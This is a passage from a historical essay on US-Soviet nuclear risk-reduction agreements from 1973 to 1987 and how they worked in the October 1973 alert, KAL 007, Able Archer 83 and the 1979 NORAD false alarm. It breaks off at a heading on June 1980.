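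Soviet leaders may sincerely have believed that a ban would make nuclear war less likely. But it would have weakened them far less than it weakened NATO, because they had the larger army. A Soviet government planning to invade Western Europe would have been as glad to sign as one that wanted only peace, so the offer was weak evidence of Soviet intentions.

The dates of Kissinger's meetings show whom he brought into the negotiation and when.

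| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May 1972 | Dobrynin gives Kissinger the Soviet draft |
| 26 July 1972 | Kissinger meets Huang Hua, China's ambassador to the United Nations |
| 28 July 1972 | Kissinger meets the British cabinet secretary, Burke Trend |
| 10 August 1972 | Kissinger meets Thomas Brimelow of the British Foreign Office |
| September 1972 | Kissinger discusses non-use with Soviet leaders in Moscow |
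| 16 February 1973 | Kissinger discusses nuclear issues with Premier Zhou Enlai in Beijing |
| 15 March 1973 | Kissinger goes over changes to a British text by telephone |
| 10 April 1973 | Kissinger and Dobrynin discuss a draft agreement |
| Early May 1973 | Kissinger negotiates with Brezhnev at Zavidovo, near Moscow |
| 14 June 1973 | Kissinger meets Huang Zhen, China's envoy in Washington |
| 22 June 1973 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign; the NATO Council discusses the agreement |

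Brimelow, a British diplomat who specialized in the Soviet Union, became in effect a co-author of the treaty, in an episode now known as Operation Hullabaloo. The arrangement was odd, since the treaty was between two other governments and most of Britain's allies did not know it existed. But it let Britain protect the nuclear guarantee on which its own security rested, and it gave Kissinger an early test of whether a European ally could accept the wording.

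Their main change was to what the parties renounced. The restraint in Article II of the signed text covers any threat or use of force that might endanger peace, including an attack with only tanks and aircraft. The text contains no promise not to use nuclear weapons.

This reversed the effect on Europe. If a Soviet army had crossed into West Germany, a non-use treaty would have barred the United States from replying with nuclear weapons. Under the signed agreement, the Soviet Union would have committed the first violation by crossing the border, and Article VI left the American duty to defend West Germany intact. The rewriting therefore directly served an alliance purpose, but it did little to make the duty to consult more precise. A drafter concerned mainly with a sudden crisis would probably have spent more effort on how the two sides would contact each other.

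Kleiman, writing in the autumn of 1973, did not know about the British role. A West German cabinet minister had told him that Washington had informed only three NATO leaders, Chancellor Willy Brandt, President Georges Pompidou and Prime Minister Edward Heath, and only in the final stages. Heath's government had in fact been informed almost a year earlier. The error suggests how well Kissinger kept the secret, and it is a reason for caution about contemporary reporting on the agreement, including some of the reporting on its motives.

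#### What China had to do with it

Kissinger took similar care with Beijing. He met Huang Hua two days before he met Trend, and Huang Zhen eight days before the signing. Helmut Sonnenfeldt (1969), in *Expansion of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel and Further Discussions on the Middle East*, recalled that a few years earlier the Johnson administration had routinely given Dobrynin detailed records of American talks with Chinese diplomats to calm Soviet suspicions. Now the Chinese needed reassurance, because a Soviet-American understanding about nuclear war could easily look like the anti-Chinese pact that Moscow had proposed in 1970.

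After the signing, Kissinger presented the agreement as a protection for China. On 25 June 1973 he told reporters that it was hard to imagine an attack on China that would not endanger international peace and security, and that such an attack would therefore be inconsistent with the agreement. The wording of Article II supports him. Kleiman thought Moscow might get around the agreement by consulting Washington shortly before an attack and then claiming it was free to act. He also doubted that any such text would restrain a Soviet leadership frightened enough to strike Chinese nuclear sites.

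How much Brezhnev was thinking of China is uncertain. According to Kleiman, Kissinger stopped in London on 9 May 1973, on his way home from Zavidovo, and told Heath that Brezhnev had said Moscow could not much longer "remain indifferent" to the growing Chinese threat. The remark reached print through at least three people, including Kissinger, who wanted British support for the agreement and had reason to tell a frightening story about China. Kleiman himself wrote of a "China rationalization", but he had also heard Soviet officials and scholars bring up China's growing nuclear force with Americans, himself included, so Kissinger cannot have made up the concern.

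#### What Nixon and Brezhnev wanted

The United States had turned down similar Soviet ideas before. When the agreement was signed, Kissinger said that Moscow had raised it twice before Brezhnev put it on the agenda in May 1972. Kleiman guessed that the two earlier approaches were those made during SALT in 1970, but the secret draft of 12 May 1972 is at least as likely to be one of them.

Some European officials told Kleiman that Watergate explained the change of heart. They believed that Nixon, weakened by the scandal over the burglary at his opponents' offices, needed a harmonious summit, and that Brezhnev took advantage of this. Watergate may well have made Nixon less willing to walk away at the end, but it cannot explain why Washington began to negotiate. The burglary took place five weeks after Dobrynin delivered the draft, and Kissinger was already working with Brimelow that August.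 Kissinger had a British text by the middle of March 1973, and the scandal did its worst damage to the White House from late March onward.

Nixon seems to have regarded the agreement mainly as something to trade. On a barely audible White House tape of 3 May 1973, he appears to tell Kissinger that they had to do this for the sake of something else like SALT. On the day of the signing, he told his press secretary, Ron Ziegler, that every war starts with a broken treaty. Judging by these remarks, he probably did not expect the text itself to prevent a war, although he may have thought that better relations with Moscow would.

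The White House played down the agreement, which suggests that it was not meant chiefly for American voters. Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that the Nixon administration tried not to publicize it too much because its European allies were wary, and Kleiman noticed the same reticence at the time. Kissinger at first gave reporters the impression that the agreement was not binding, and Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly said that it "does not mean a hell of a lot". Kissinger did claim a practical benefit, saying that such an agreement might have prevented several of the Berlin crises. On the whole, though, the political benefit at home came from a successful summit, and the agreement was part of what Moscow wanted in return for one.

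Soviet officials made far more of the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. Brezhnev's spokesman called it "one of the most significant agreements in contemporary international relations". Soviet commentators ranked it first among the twenty or so summit agreements since May 1972, a period that also produced the treaty limiting the two countries' missile defenses. Brezhnev spoke of the two powers' "special responsibility" for world peace. The agreement's wording made such claims easier to support. Its preamble, as reproduced in Alpha History's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War (1973)*, speaks of reducing the danger of nuclear war "anywhere in the world". The agreement also promised consultation, and French officials observed that Washington had refused its own allies a comparable promise when Charles de Gaulle asked for one between 1958 and 1962.

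The desire for equal standing with the United States is the best-supported Soviet motive because Soviet officials expressed it publicly. But their statements were also useful as propaganda, and governments may praise an agreement for reasons they don't admit. A wish to split NATO is harder to establish. Western officials inferred it from what the non-use draft would have done to the alliance, and from the suspicion that any private deal between the superpowers was bound to cause in Bonn and Paris. Soviet leaders might have proposed such a draft to damage NATO, or simply to protect their country from nuclear attack.

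In 1970 Dobrynin was ready to drop the clause on joint action, and in 1973 Brezhnev signed a text without the ban on nuclear use. Each time Moscow gave up the clause that would have changed what the two powers could do, and kept an agreement it could present as a partnership. If depriving NATO of its nuclear threat had been essential to the Soviet leadership, Brezhnev probably would not have accepted Article VI and then celebrated. The simpler reading is that Moscow valued the political relationship most and accepted the best terms it could get on the rest, though Brezhnev may have seen the agreement as a first step toward a stronger ban.

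### 1987: how crisis centers became message centers

The idea for the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers came from Congress. In the early 1980s two members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, the Georgia Democrat Sam Nunn and the Virginia Republican John Warner, called for "crisis control centers" in the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, the centers would pass on information about missile launches, nuclear accidents and naval incidents in ordinary times, and would serve as an additional channel alongside the hotline in a crisis.

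This proposal addressed accidents and crises more directly than the 1973 agreement did. The senators had identified particular events that one government might need to hear about from the other. Much of what they proposed did not remain a requirement.

| What Nunn and Warner wanted the centers to handle | What the 1987 agreement required |
|---|---|
| Missile launches | Notices under the 1971 and 1972 agreements |
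| Nuclear accidents | Nothing, though either side may send a message |
| Naval incidents | Only notices of missile launches at sea |
| Communication during a crisis | Nothing; the official history rules out crisis management |

Critics charge that the Reagan administration shrank the plan, while according to CIA reports, Moscow insisted on a strictly nuclear role for the centers. Both claims may be true, because they concern different cuts. A Soviet demand to keep to nuclear matters would help explain why the centers do not handle collisions and near misses between warships. It would not explain why they have no duty to report nuclear accidents or why they lost a role in nuclear crises, since both are nuclear matters.

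The order of events also suggests that Washington did at least some of the narrowing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the administration "refined" the senators' concept after considerable discussion, and only then presented it formally to the Soviet side at the Geneva summit of November 1985. "Refined" leaves unclear what the administration took out, but the plan had clearly changed before Soviet negotiators received a formal American offer. The CIA reports are also intelligence about an opponent in the middle of a negotiation, and the Soviets might have insisted on narrow limits in response to an American position that was already narrow.

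There were good reasons for caution. A permanent staff with a mandate to manage crises might contradict the president's hotline messages, which could be worse than having no such staff. The 1971 agreement also already directed urgent messages about accidents to the hotline. For these reasons, a government that took the danger of war seriously could have chosen the 1987 design. A government that wanted to satisfy two influential senators while conceding as little as possible could also have chosen it, so the text alone doesn't show which motive was behind it.

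The two governments' next steps reveal more about their motives. They point to a need for a channel for arms control notifications, which had little to do with either accidents or publicity. In Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev set up a joint group of experts to study the idea, and the group settled on these notifications as the centers' main business. On 8 December 1987, less than three months after the ceremony for the centers, the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles and allowed inspectors onto each other's bases. The inspections created a large new source of notifications, including flight plans, lists of names and arrival times, which the treaty required the governments to send through the centers.

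Officials worked hard on the practical arrangements for inspections and communications. In the spring of 1988, Soviet and American experts met in Washington, Moscow and Vienna to settle the details of inspections, and the directors of the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers met in April to agree on how to exchange messages. The two sides drew up more than three dozen standard message forms for the INF Treaty. Seventeen people ran the American center around the clock from a room on the seventh floor of the State Department, with communications specialists and Russian linguists on every shift.

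The three dozen forms are strong evidence that the agreement was not made only for show, because governments do not usually put that much work into a symbolic gesture. But the forms were for verifying the INF Treaty, a disarmament agreement. They are evidence that both sides wanted that treaty to work, and do not show that the two sides put the same effort into preparing officers for a lost warhead or a false alarm.

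Major General Vladimir Medvedev, the director of the Moscow center and so an interested party, gave a direct Soviet account of 1987 in a 1989 interview with *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the Soviet army newspaper. He attributed the center to "new political thinking", Gorbachev's name for his approach to foreign affairs, and said that the two sides had prepared and signed the agreement "quickly" in the late summer of 1987. A serving general could hardly have credited anything else in that newspaper, so his account of the center's work is more useful. In the fall of 1987, while the INF Treaty was still under negotiation, Moscow assigned the center to handle the treaty's official messages, carry out inspections, and escort American inspectors. Medvedev called this a "new and considerable task". The center was in the Ministry of Defense, where it could give orders about missile bases, and its most important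 duty was one that Nunn and Warner had never proposed.

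## What happened in the crises of 1973 and 1983

The Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement was less than four months old when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The Soviet Union armed the attackers and the United States armed Israel, so the war soon set the agreement's two signatories against each other. In the autumn of 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, and a NATO exercise may have frightened Soviet leaders. In each crisis, it matters whether an agreement imposed a duty, whether the governments honored it, which channel they used to communicate, and whether compliance would have changed the outcome.

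### October 1973: from cease-fire to nuclear alert

Brezhnev had warned Nixon about the Middle East the day after they signed the agreement. According to *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, Brezhnev kept Nixon up late in California on 23 June to argue that they had to end "this warlike situation". Nixon agreed that the matter was urgent but made no decision that night.

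By mid-October both superpowers were flying weapons to their clients. Secretary of State Kissinger went to Moscow and agreed with Brezhnev on a cease-fire, which the United Nations Security Council adopted as Resolution 338. On his way home he stopped in Israel and told Prime Minister Golda Meir that there would be "no violent protests from Washington" if her forces moved during the night while he was flying. The cease-fire took effect on the evening of 22 October and broke down within hours. It is unclear who moved first, but Israeli forces then pushed across the Suez Canal in strength and surrounded Egypt's Third Army. Brezhnev began to suspect that Kissinger had made a secret deal with the Israelis.

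The two governments were in close contact at this stage. On the morning of 23 October, a Soviet diplomat read Kissinger a protest from Brezhnev by telephone. Brezhnev then sent two messages over the hotline. *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973), the official copy of the first, records its arrival at 12:36 p.m. and Nixon's answer at 1:10 p.m. The next morning, according to the National Security Archive, Kissinger promised Dobrynin that an American military attaché would go to the Israeli army to make sure it was not attacking.

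The dispute that led to the alert was over whether Soviet and American troops should police the cease-fire, as Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had asked. Moscow planned to support the idea at the United Nations, and Kissinger was determined to stop it. He told Dobrynin early that evening, "If you want confrontation, we will have to have one."

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October, about 10 p.m. | Dobrynin dictates a new letter from Brezhnev to Kissinger by telephone |
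| 10:20 p.m. | Kissinger discusses it with Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff |
| 11:41 p.m. | Admiral Moorer orders American forces to DEFCON 3 |
| 11:55 p.m. | The White House sends Sadat a message meant to make him withdraw his invitation to Soviet troops |
| 25 October, 5:40 a.m. | A reply in Nixon's name reaches the Soviet embassy |
| 3:40 p.m. | Brezhnev's answer reaches Kissinger |

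*Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973) proposed that the Soviet Union and the United States urgently send troops to Egypt to enforce the cease-fire. Brezhnev wrote that if Washington would not act jointly, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". He asked for an "immediate and clear reply".

DEFCON, short for Defense Readiness Condition, is a scale from 5 (ordinary peacetime) to 1 (maximum readiness for war). At DEFCON 3, American nuclear units went to what Burr describes as their highest state of peacetime alert. DEFCON 2 would have readied them for imminent use. The officials who met that night also alerted the 82nd Airborne Division and ordered aircraft carriers toward the eastern Mediterranean.

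American officials had some reason to think that Soviet troops might be going to Egypt. Some East German units were on alert, and the Soviets were preparing transport planes to fly there from Budapest. The Soviet airlift of supplies to Egypt had also paused, which the officials wrongly took as a sign that troops would be flown in next. Kissinger and Haig also believed that Moscow was exploiting Watergate. "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning President," Kissinger told Haig by phone.

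Nixon's role is disputed. In his memoirs he wrote that he had asked for a firm reaction and that words alone were no longer enough. According to Burr, Nixon was overwhelmed by Watergate, did not see Brezhnev's letter until the next day, and took no part in the discussions. If Burr is right, Nixon had signed the consultation agreement but was absent when his advisers decided how to respond.

The news agency JTA, citing CIA briefings declassified later, reports that the United States instead called the alert because it had intelligence that Soviet nuclear weapons were on their way to Egypt. On 31 October, Kissinger told the British ambassador about a Soviet ship that had apparently carried such weapons through the Bosporus. Three weeks later, however, he told the press that there was no "confirmed evidence" of nuclear weapons arriving in Egypt. The ship may have added to the worry, but the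 records of discussions on the night of the alert center on Brezhnev's letter.

### What Moscow knew, and when

Washington did not tell Moscow about the alert beforehand. *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, the State Department's official collection of documents on the crisis, contains no message to Brezhnev between the alert order and a letter that reached the embassy six hours later, at 5:40 a.m. According to Burr, that letter contained a refusal, a counter-offer and an accusation, but no notice that American nuclear forces were on alert.

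Soviet records support the same conclusion. Dobrynin learned of the alert from the radio. He wrote in a top-secret note, *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (1973), that stations were already reporting higher readiness at American bases before Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy, called him. Brezhnev complained over the hotline on 26 October that the alert had surprised him. Nixon replied over the hotline at 2:18 the next morning, about fifty hours after Moorer's order, and explained that Washington had taken the threat of unilateral steps seriously. Kissinger had given Dobrynin a different explanation by telephone on 25 October, saying that "domestic considerations" had been decisive. Burr considers that claim misleading.

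Kissinger seems to have kept quiet to avoid a public confrontation. He thought he could keep the alert secret from the press, while Soviet intelligence would presumably notice it and draw the intended conclusion. Soviet officers therefore had to guess why American nuclear forces had raised their readiness, and the agreements of the 1970s were supposed to reduce that kind of guesswork.

Dobrynin guessed that the alert was for show. He thought the White House wanted to distract attention from Israel's conduct and from Watergate, and to claim credit later for stopping a Soviet intervention. This cynical reading was calming because it did not involve an American attack. A more nervous government might have taken the same radio reports as signs of one.

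### How each side used the 1973 agreement

In the reply of 25 October, Nixon's advisers wrote that unilateral Soviet action would violate the promise of restraint in Article II of the Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement. They said it would also violate the Basic Principles, a statement of good conduct that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in 1972. The advisers invoked Article II against Moscow six hours after raising the alert level of their own nuclear forces.

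The charge against Moscow was weaker than it sounded. Sadat had asked for Soviet troops, and a state may normally invite foreign forces onto its territory. Article II could still apply, because the troops might have fought the Israelis, and even threatening to send them was a threat of force. But on that reading, Washington's worldwide nuclear alert was also a threat that endangered international peace, and Moscow could have made the same charge.

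In his note, Dobrynin suggested a countercharge. Moscow would criticize the White House for fanning a nuclear "psychosis" and invoke Article IV, the duty to consult, to ask Nixon to explain the alert. Dobrynin also drafted a sentence for the Soviet representative to read out at the Security Council. The 1973 agreement allows this kind of publicity. According to the State Department's summary, the parties may tell the United Nations and other countries about their consultations.

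Dobrynin said openly that he wanted to "neutralize" the White House's propaganda. He also seems to have been unclear about the text, since the right to request information comes from the 1971 agreement, not from Article IV.

Moscow did not take his advice. In the answer recorded in Dobrynin (1973), *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*, Brezhnev mentioned neither the alert nor Article IV. He disputed the American claim that the fighting had stopped, announced that he had sent seventy Soviet representatives to observe the cease-fire, and agreed to work with American observers. He did not mention Soviet troops again. Kissinger was visibly pleased and told Dobrynin he had hoped for such an answer but had not been sure he would get it. The Security Council voted the same day to create a United Nations force, and the danger of Soviet intervention faded.

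### Did the consultation duty fail?

Skeptics can argue that the duty failed its first test. Article IV applies when relations "appear to involve the risk of a nuclear conflict". Nixon later called Brezhnev's message perhaps the most serious threat to Soviet-American relations since the Cuban missile crisis. If American officials believed that at the time, they could hardly have thought the duty did not apply. Yet they took more than seven and a half hours to reply, and meanwhile put nuclear forces on alert.

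Washington arguably complied with the letter of the agreement, because the two governments did consult. Brezhnev's letter proposed joint action, and the American reply included a counter-proposal, a temporary group of Soviet and American non-combat personnel to help the United Nations observers. Article IV does not set a deadline or forbid a government to raise its alert level first. But if a government can meet its duty to consult by ordering a nuclear alert and replying at dawn, that duty would rarely restrain anyone.

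The agreement also probably did not produce the messages. The hotline and Dobrynin's direct line to Kissinger both existed before 1973, and leaders had used the hotline in the 1967 war, when they had no duty to consult. The most important message of the crisis did not go over the hotline. In Burr's account, Dobrynin dictated the letter to Kissinger by telephone. The State Department's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* calls it a hotline message, but Burr's account is more convincing because the archive copy lacks the secrecy markings on the hotline messages of 23 and 26 October. The telephone was also faster. Brezhnev's hotline message of 26 October began to arrive shortly after 9 p.m., but the White House Situation Room did not log its receipt until 11:35.

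Another argument for the agreement is that it gave each side a standard to invoke, but Washington used it to accuse Moscow and Dobrynin used it to win an argument in public. There is no sign that Article II influenced Brezhnev's retreat. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who worked with the leadership during the crisis, recalled that Brezhnev added the threat of unilateral action himself to put pressure on Washington, and that nobody in the Politburo intended to send troops. If Israelyan was right, Brezhnev had little to retreat from, and neither the agreement nor the alert deserves much credit for stopping him. Israelyan wrote long afterward, but the mild Soviet answer is consistent with his account.

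Earlier consultation would probably not have prevented the alert that night. If Kissinger had telephoned Dobrynin at eleven o'clock and asked whether Soviet troops were about to leave for Egypt, an honest answer from the Politburo would have been no. But Brezhnev's threat worked only if Washington was unsure, so Moscow was unlikely to give a clear answer, and Kissinger might not have believed one. He later said that he had not thought the letter a bluff, but that it made no difference because "we could not run the risk".

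A short notice of the alert would have been more useful. Washington could have told Moscow at midnight that it was raising its readiness because of Brezhnev's letter and did not intend to attack. This would have delivered the same warning and made a dangerous misreading less likely. Soviet leaders did not panic, so the notice might have changed nothing, but nobody in Washington could have known that when the order went out.

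Kissinger had a political reason not to consult more fully. On 20 October Nixon had wanted the two superpowers to impose a peace settlement together, but Kissinger had ignored the instruction because he wanted to push the Soviet Union out of Middle East diplomacy. In his letter, Brezhnev appealed to an "understanding" to act jointly and called for the two powers to apply it "on a concrete case". Settling the crisis jointly would have given Moscow the partnership Kissinger was trying to deny it, which made the duty to consult hard to keep.

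The two governments' contacts were most useful in the exchange that followed over the Third Army. On 26 October the trapped Egyptian troops were running short of supplies, and Brezhnev asked Nixon over the hotline to make Israel let food and medicine through. Kissinger, who was already pressing the Israelis, sent their ambassador a copy of the message and warned him that the Soviets would not allow the army's destruction. By 6:20 the next morning Israel had accepted an Egyptian proposal for talks and a supply convoy. Sadat's appeals and Kissinger's own threats probably mattered more, but the Soviet message gave Kissinger something to show the Israelis. Brezhnev needed the hotline to send it, but not the 1973 agreement.

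The agreement might still have helped indirectly, as part of a better relationship. On 23 October Kissinger told his staff that without close ties to Moscow the war "could have easily escalated". A week later Dobrynin met Nixon at Camp David for more than two and a half hours, a meeting he described in *Record of a Conversation with US President R. Nixon* (Dobrynin, 1973). According to Kissinger's account of the meeting, Dobrynin said that Brezhnev had made a very difficult decision to preserve good relations. Kissinger and Dobrynin both had reasons to praise a relationship they had built. Those good relations may have misled Brezhnev, who expected Washington to receive his letter as a partner would and, according to Israelyan, did not foresee a military response. At Camp David, Dobrynin asked what kind of relationship it was "if one letter produces an alert".

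### Korean Air Lines flight 007

Relations were much worse by 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people aboard. The Boeing 747 had strayed far off course between Anchorage and Seoul. An American reconnaissance plane had been flying off the Soviet coast that night, and Soviet air defense officers seem to have mistaken the airliner for another reconnaissance plane.

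None of the obligations in the agreements covered the event. Soviet radar crews were tracking a single aircraft, not a possible missile, so the 1971 rule on warning systems did not apply. The 1973 agreement required consultation only if a dispute appeared to threaten nuclear war, and neither government claimed that this one did.

A call could have saved Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. The airliner spent about two hours in or near Soviet airspace, long enough for someone to ask controllers in Japan or Alaska whether they were missing a plane. But regional air defense commanders had to decide what to do about it, and the hotline connected heads of government. To use it, a Soviet commander would have had to send his question through the Kremlin to the White House, where nobody knew the airliner was off course. American and Japanese listening posts had recorded the Soviet pilots' radio traffic,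 but analysts worked out what had happened only afterward.

After the shootdown, the two governments communicated mainly by accusing each other in public. Moscow did not at first admit that its fighter had destroyed the plane, and American officials played recordings of the Soviet pilot at the Security Council. More urgent messages would hardly have helped, because the dispute was over blame. The practical remedy came in 1985, when the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to link their air traffic control centers in the North Pacific so that anyone who spotted a lost airliner could contact the forces that might shoot at it.

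### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for requesting and authorizing the use of nuclear weapons. NATO ran the exercise every year, but this time it tried new message formats and included periods of radio silence. The timing was poor because the airliner had been destroyed ten weeks earlier, a Soviet warning system had falsely reported American missiles in late September, and NATO was about to station new American missiles in West Germany. Since 1981 the KGB had also been running a program called RYaN to collect signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

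NATO had no obligation to tell Moscow about the exercise.

| Agreement in force in November 1983 | Why it did not require notice of Able Archer |
|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | It requires governments to deliver messages, not to send them |
| Accidents Measures Agreement (1971) | The exercise involved no accident, unidentified object or missile launch |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | The exercise took place in headquarters, not between ships |
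| Prevention of Nuclear War Agreement (1973) | It contains no rule on exercises, only a duty to consult if nuclear war appears possible |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Its political commitment covers maneuvers of more than 25,000 troops |

The Helsinki Final Act, a declaration by 35 European and North American states, came closest to covering command exercises. But its signatories were worried about armies massing near borders, so they based its thresholds on the number of soldiers in the field, and a command exercise can rehearse nuclear war with very few. The thresholds reflect what negotiators in the 1970s feared and what the other side could verify, and a message exercise inside a bunker was neither feared nor verifiable.

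How frightened the Soviet leaders were is still in dispute. In February 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence work for the White House, finished a secret report on the episode, which the government released in 2015. The board cited unusual Soviet steps during the exercise, including higher readiness in air units in East Germany and Poland. It concluded that Washington might have unintentionally put relations on a hair trigger. It also criticized American intelligence estimates from 1984 for too confidently dismissing the idea that Soviet fear was real.

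Later historians have questioned this. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used records from the former Soviet bloc to argue that Moscow knew Able Archer was an exercise and did not expect an attack. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Soviet commanders could have raised the readiness of some aircraft as a precaution against an attack their leaders thought unlikely. The board had good evidence of military activity but could only infer what the Politburo believed. Miles's evidence is closer to the Soviet side, but the most important Kremlin and military files remain closed. Moscow may have worried even if allied archives show no panic.

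Article IV of the 1973 agreement obliged Soviet leaders to consult the United States at once if they thought nuclear war was near, but no Soviet inquiry about the exercise has come to light. The lack of a known inquiry fits Miles's view that they were not very afraid. It is weak evidence, though, because a government that suspects a surprise attack may not want to reveal its suspicion to the attacker, or may expect only lies in reply. American leaders had no such reason to consult, since they did not know during the exercise that Moscow might be alarmed.

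A notice from NATO would probably have helped only a little. Soviet intelligence already knew about the yearly exercise, and its officers were trained to fear a real attack under cover of one, which an attacker would precede with the same notice. A fuller message describing the new procedures and radio silences in advance could have made them less surprising, but NATO commanders regarded those details as secret.

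In 1983, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, limited the danger by advising against raising American readiness when he saw signs of the Soviet alert. He acted on instinct, without knowing how worried Moscow might be. In October 1973, American officials had more information than he did, but they responded to a similarly ambiguous Soviet move by putting their own forces on alert.

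Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, reported that Moscow had taken Able Archer seriously. British officials then proposed that NATO routinely tell the Soviet Union about exercises with a nuclear element. Even the 1989 exercise agreement would not have covered Able Archer.

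## What happened in false alarms and weapons accidents

The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement covered both false alarms and weapons accidents, which call for different messages. When a nuclear weapon burns or sinks, its owner knows what happened and can reassure the other side. In a false alarm, the government whose screens show incoming missiles needs reassurance, and it can only ask its rival whether the missiles are real.

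The two governments later prepared messages for both cases. On 30 September 1976 they signed a protocol in Geneva that reduced the most urgent notices to a code word and a number. An Air Force colonel at the Pentagon, Drennon (1977), in *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis*, described the system for the White House. Each code stood for a full text that both sides already held:

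- ATOM 111 reports an accidental or unexplained incident in which a nuclear weapon might detonate.
- ATOM 222 reports unidentified objects on missile warning systems and asks for urgent clarification.
- ATOM 333 reports interference with those systems and asks for urgent clarification.
- ATOM 444 reports that a missile without a nuclear warhead has strayed after a failed launch.
- ATOM 555 asks the other side to explain a nuclear incident that the sender has detected.
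- ATOM 666 reports an unexplained nuclear incident that might make the sender's own actions look hostile.

Under the protocol, a government that receives one of the three requests for clarification must urgently send appropriate information. This filled a gap in the 1971 agreement, which contains no duty to answer. But the protocol kept the condition that the event "could create a risk" of nuclear war, so it did not resolve the dispute over false alarms.

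The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) suggests that the protocol may have been entirely secret until the Carter Library released it in 2013. Because a secret code could not impress voters or allies, the protocol is good evidence that some officials on both sides wanted the 1971 agreement to work in an emergency.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

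On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning command, showed 1,400 approaching Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command center and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, traces the picture to attack-simulation software that NORAD was testing on one of its computers. The simulation somehow passed into the live display. Press reports based on Pentagon briefings blamed a man for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

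NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. In a cable for NATO governments, the Department of State (1979) said that no strategic nuclear unit had taken any step toward a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. The department wanted to calm the allies, and its cable got at least one related fact wrong by blaming the fighters' takeoff on an earlier alert that, according to the National Security Archive, never happened.

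According to the cable, every command had identified the alarm data as false in less than six minutes, while the Archive reports that NORAD took eight minutes to reach its conclusion. The deciding evidence was that the satellites and radars had detected no launch.

Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later Secretary of Defense, gave a more dramatic account in his 1996 memoir. He wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was one minute from telephoning Carter when his military assistant, William Odom, called to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and it may combine two alarms. Gates mentions the exercise tape of November 1979 but puts the call at three in the morning, close to the hour of an alarm in June 1980.

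Article 3 of the 1971 agreement arguably required the United States to notify the Soviet Union during the alarm, because the screens showed many missiles that nobody could explain. The United States almost certainly sent no notice. Drennon's paper shows that every hotline message needed the president's approval, and nobody told Carter or his defense secretary, Harold Brown, about the alarm while it lasted.

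### Brezhnev's complaint and the American reply

On 13 November, Dobrynin brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance an oral message from Brezhnev to Carter, and Vance (1979) attached the text to his report to the president that day. Brezhnev said he had received reports that American equipment had wrongly signaled a nuclear attack, an error "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the same reports, nobody had informed Carter, which Brezhnev thought made matters worse. He said the world could find itself "on the brink of a precipice" without the American president knowing. He added that such errors must be excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent".

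The Soviet government had the best reason to allege a breach of the 1971 agreement, but Brezhnev did not mention the agreement or complain that Washington had failed to notify him. He cited only "reports", probably from the press, which suggests that no American explanation had reached him in the four days since the alarm. Soviet officials may have thought that Article 3 did not cover a computer fault. They may also have wanted to avoid a precedent that would oblige them to report their own.

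American officials argued for three weeks about how to answer Brezhnev's message. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called it "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and wanted a sharp reply. He had some evidence for this view, since the Soviet news agency TASS had published similar comments and NATO ministers were about to decide whether to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Odom feared that Moscow would use the alarm to bring antinuclear protesters into the streets.

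Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, treated Brezhnev's worry as sincere. In a 16 November memo, published by the National Security Archive, he wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He asked whether U.S. officials would also worry if they learned of a similar Soviet alarm. Shulman drafted a reply that called the Soviet concern understandable and agreed that there should be no errors in such matters.

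He lost the argument, partly because Vance approved the harsher version by mistake. On 4 December a State Department official, Robert Barry, delivered the reply to Aleksandr Bessmertnykh at the Soviet embassy. In it, the United States called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under "reliable control". The Soviets answered on 19 December that they had not wanted polemics and had sent the message out of "profound and natural concern".

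Washington put informing NATO ahead of answering Moscow. Its cable explaining the cause of the false alarm to NATO is dated 28 November, six days before its reply to Moscow. The cable's drafters wanted to protect the coming missile decision. Brezhnev probably had the same decision in mind, but his concern could still have been sincere, and Shulman's question about a Soviet false alert had no good answer.

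### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

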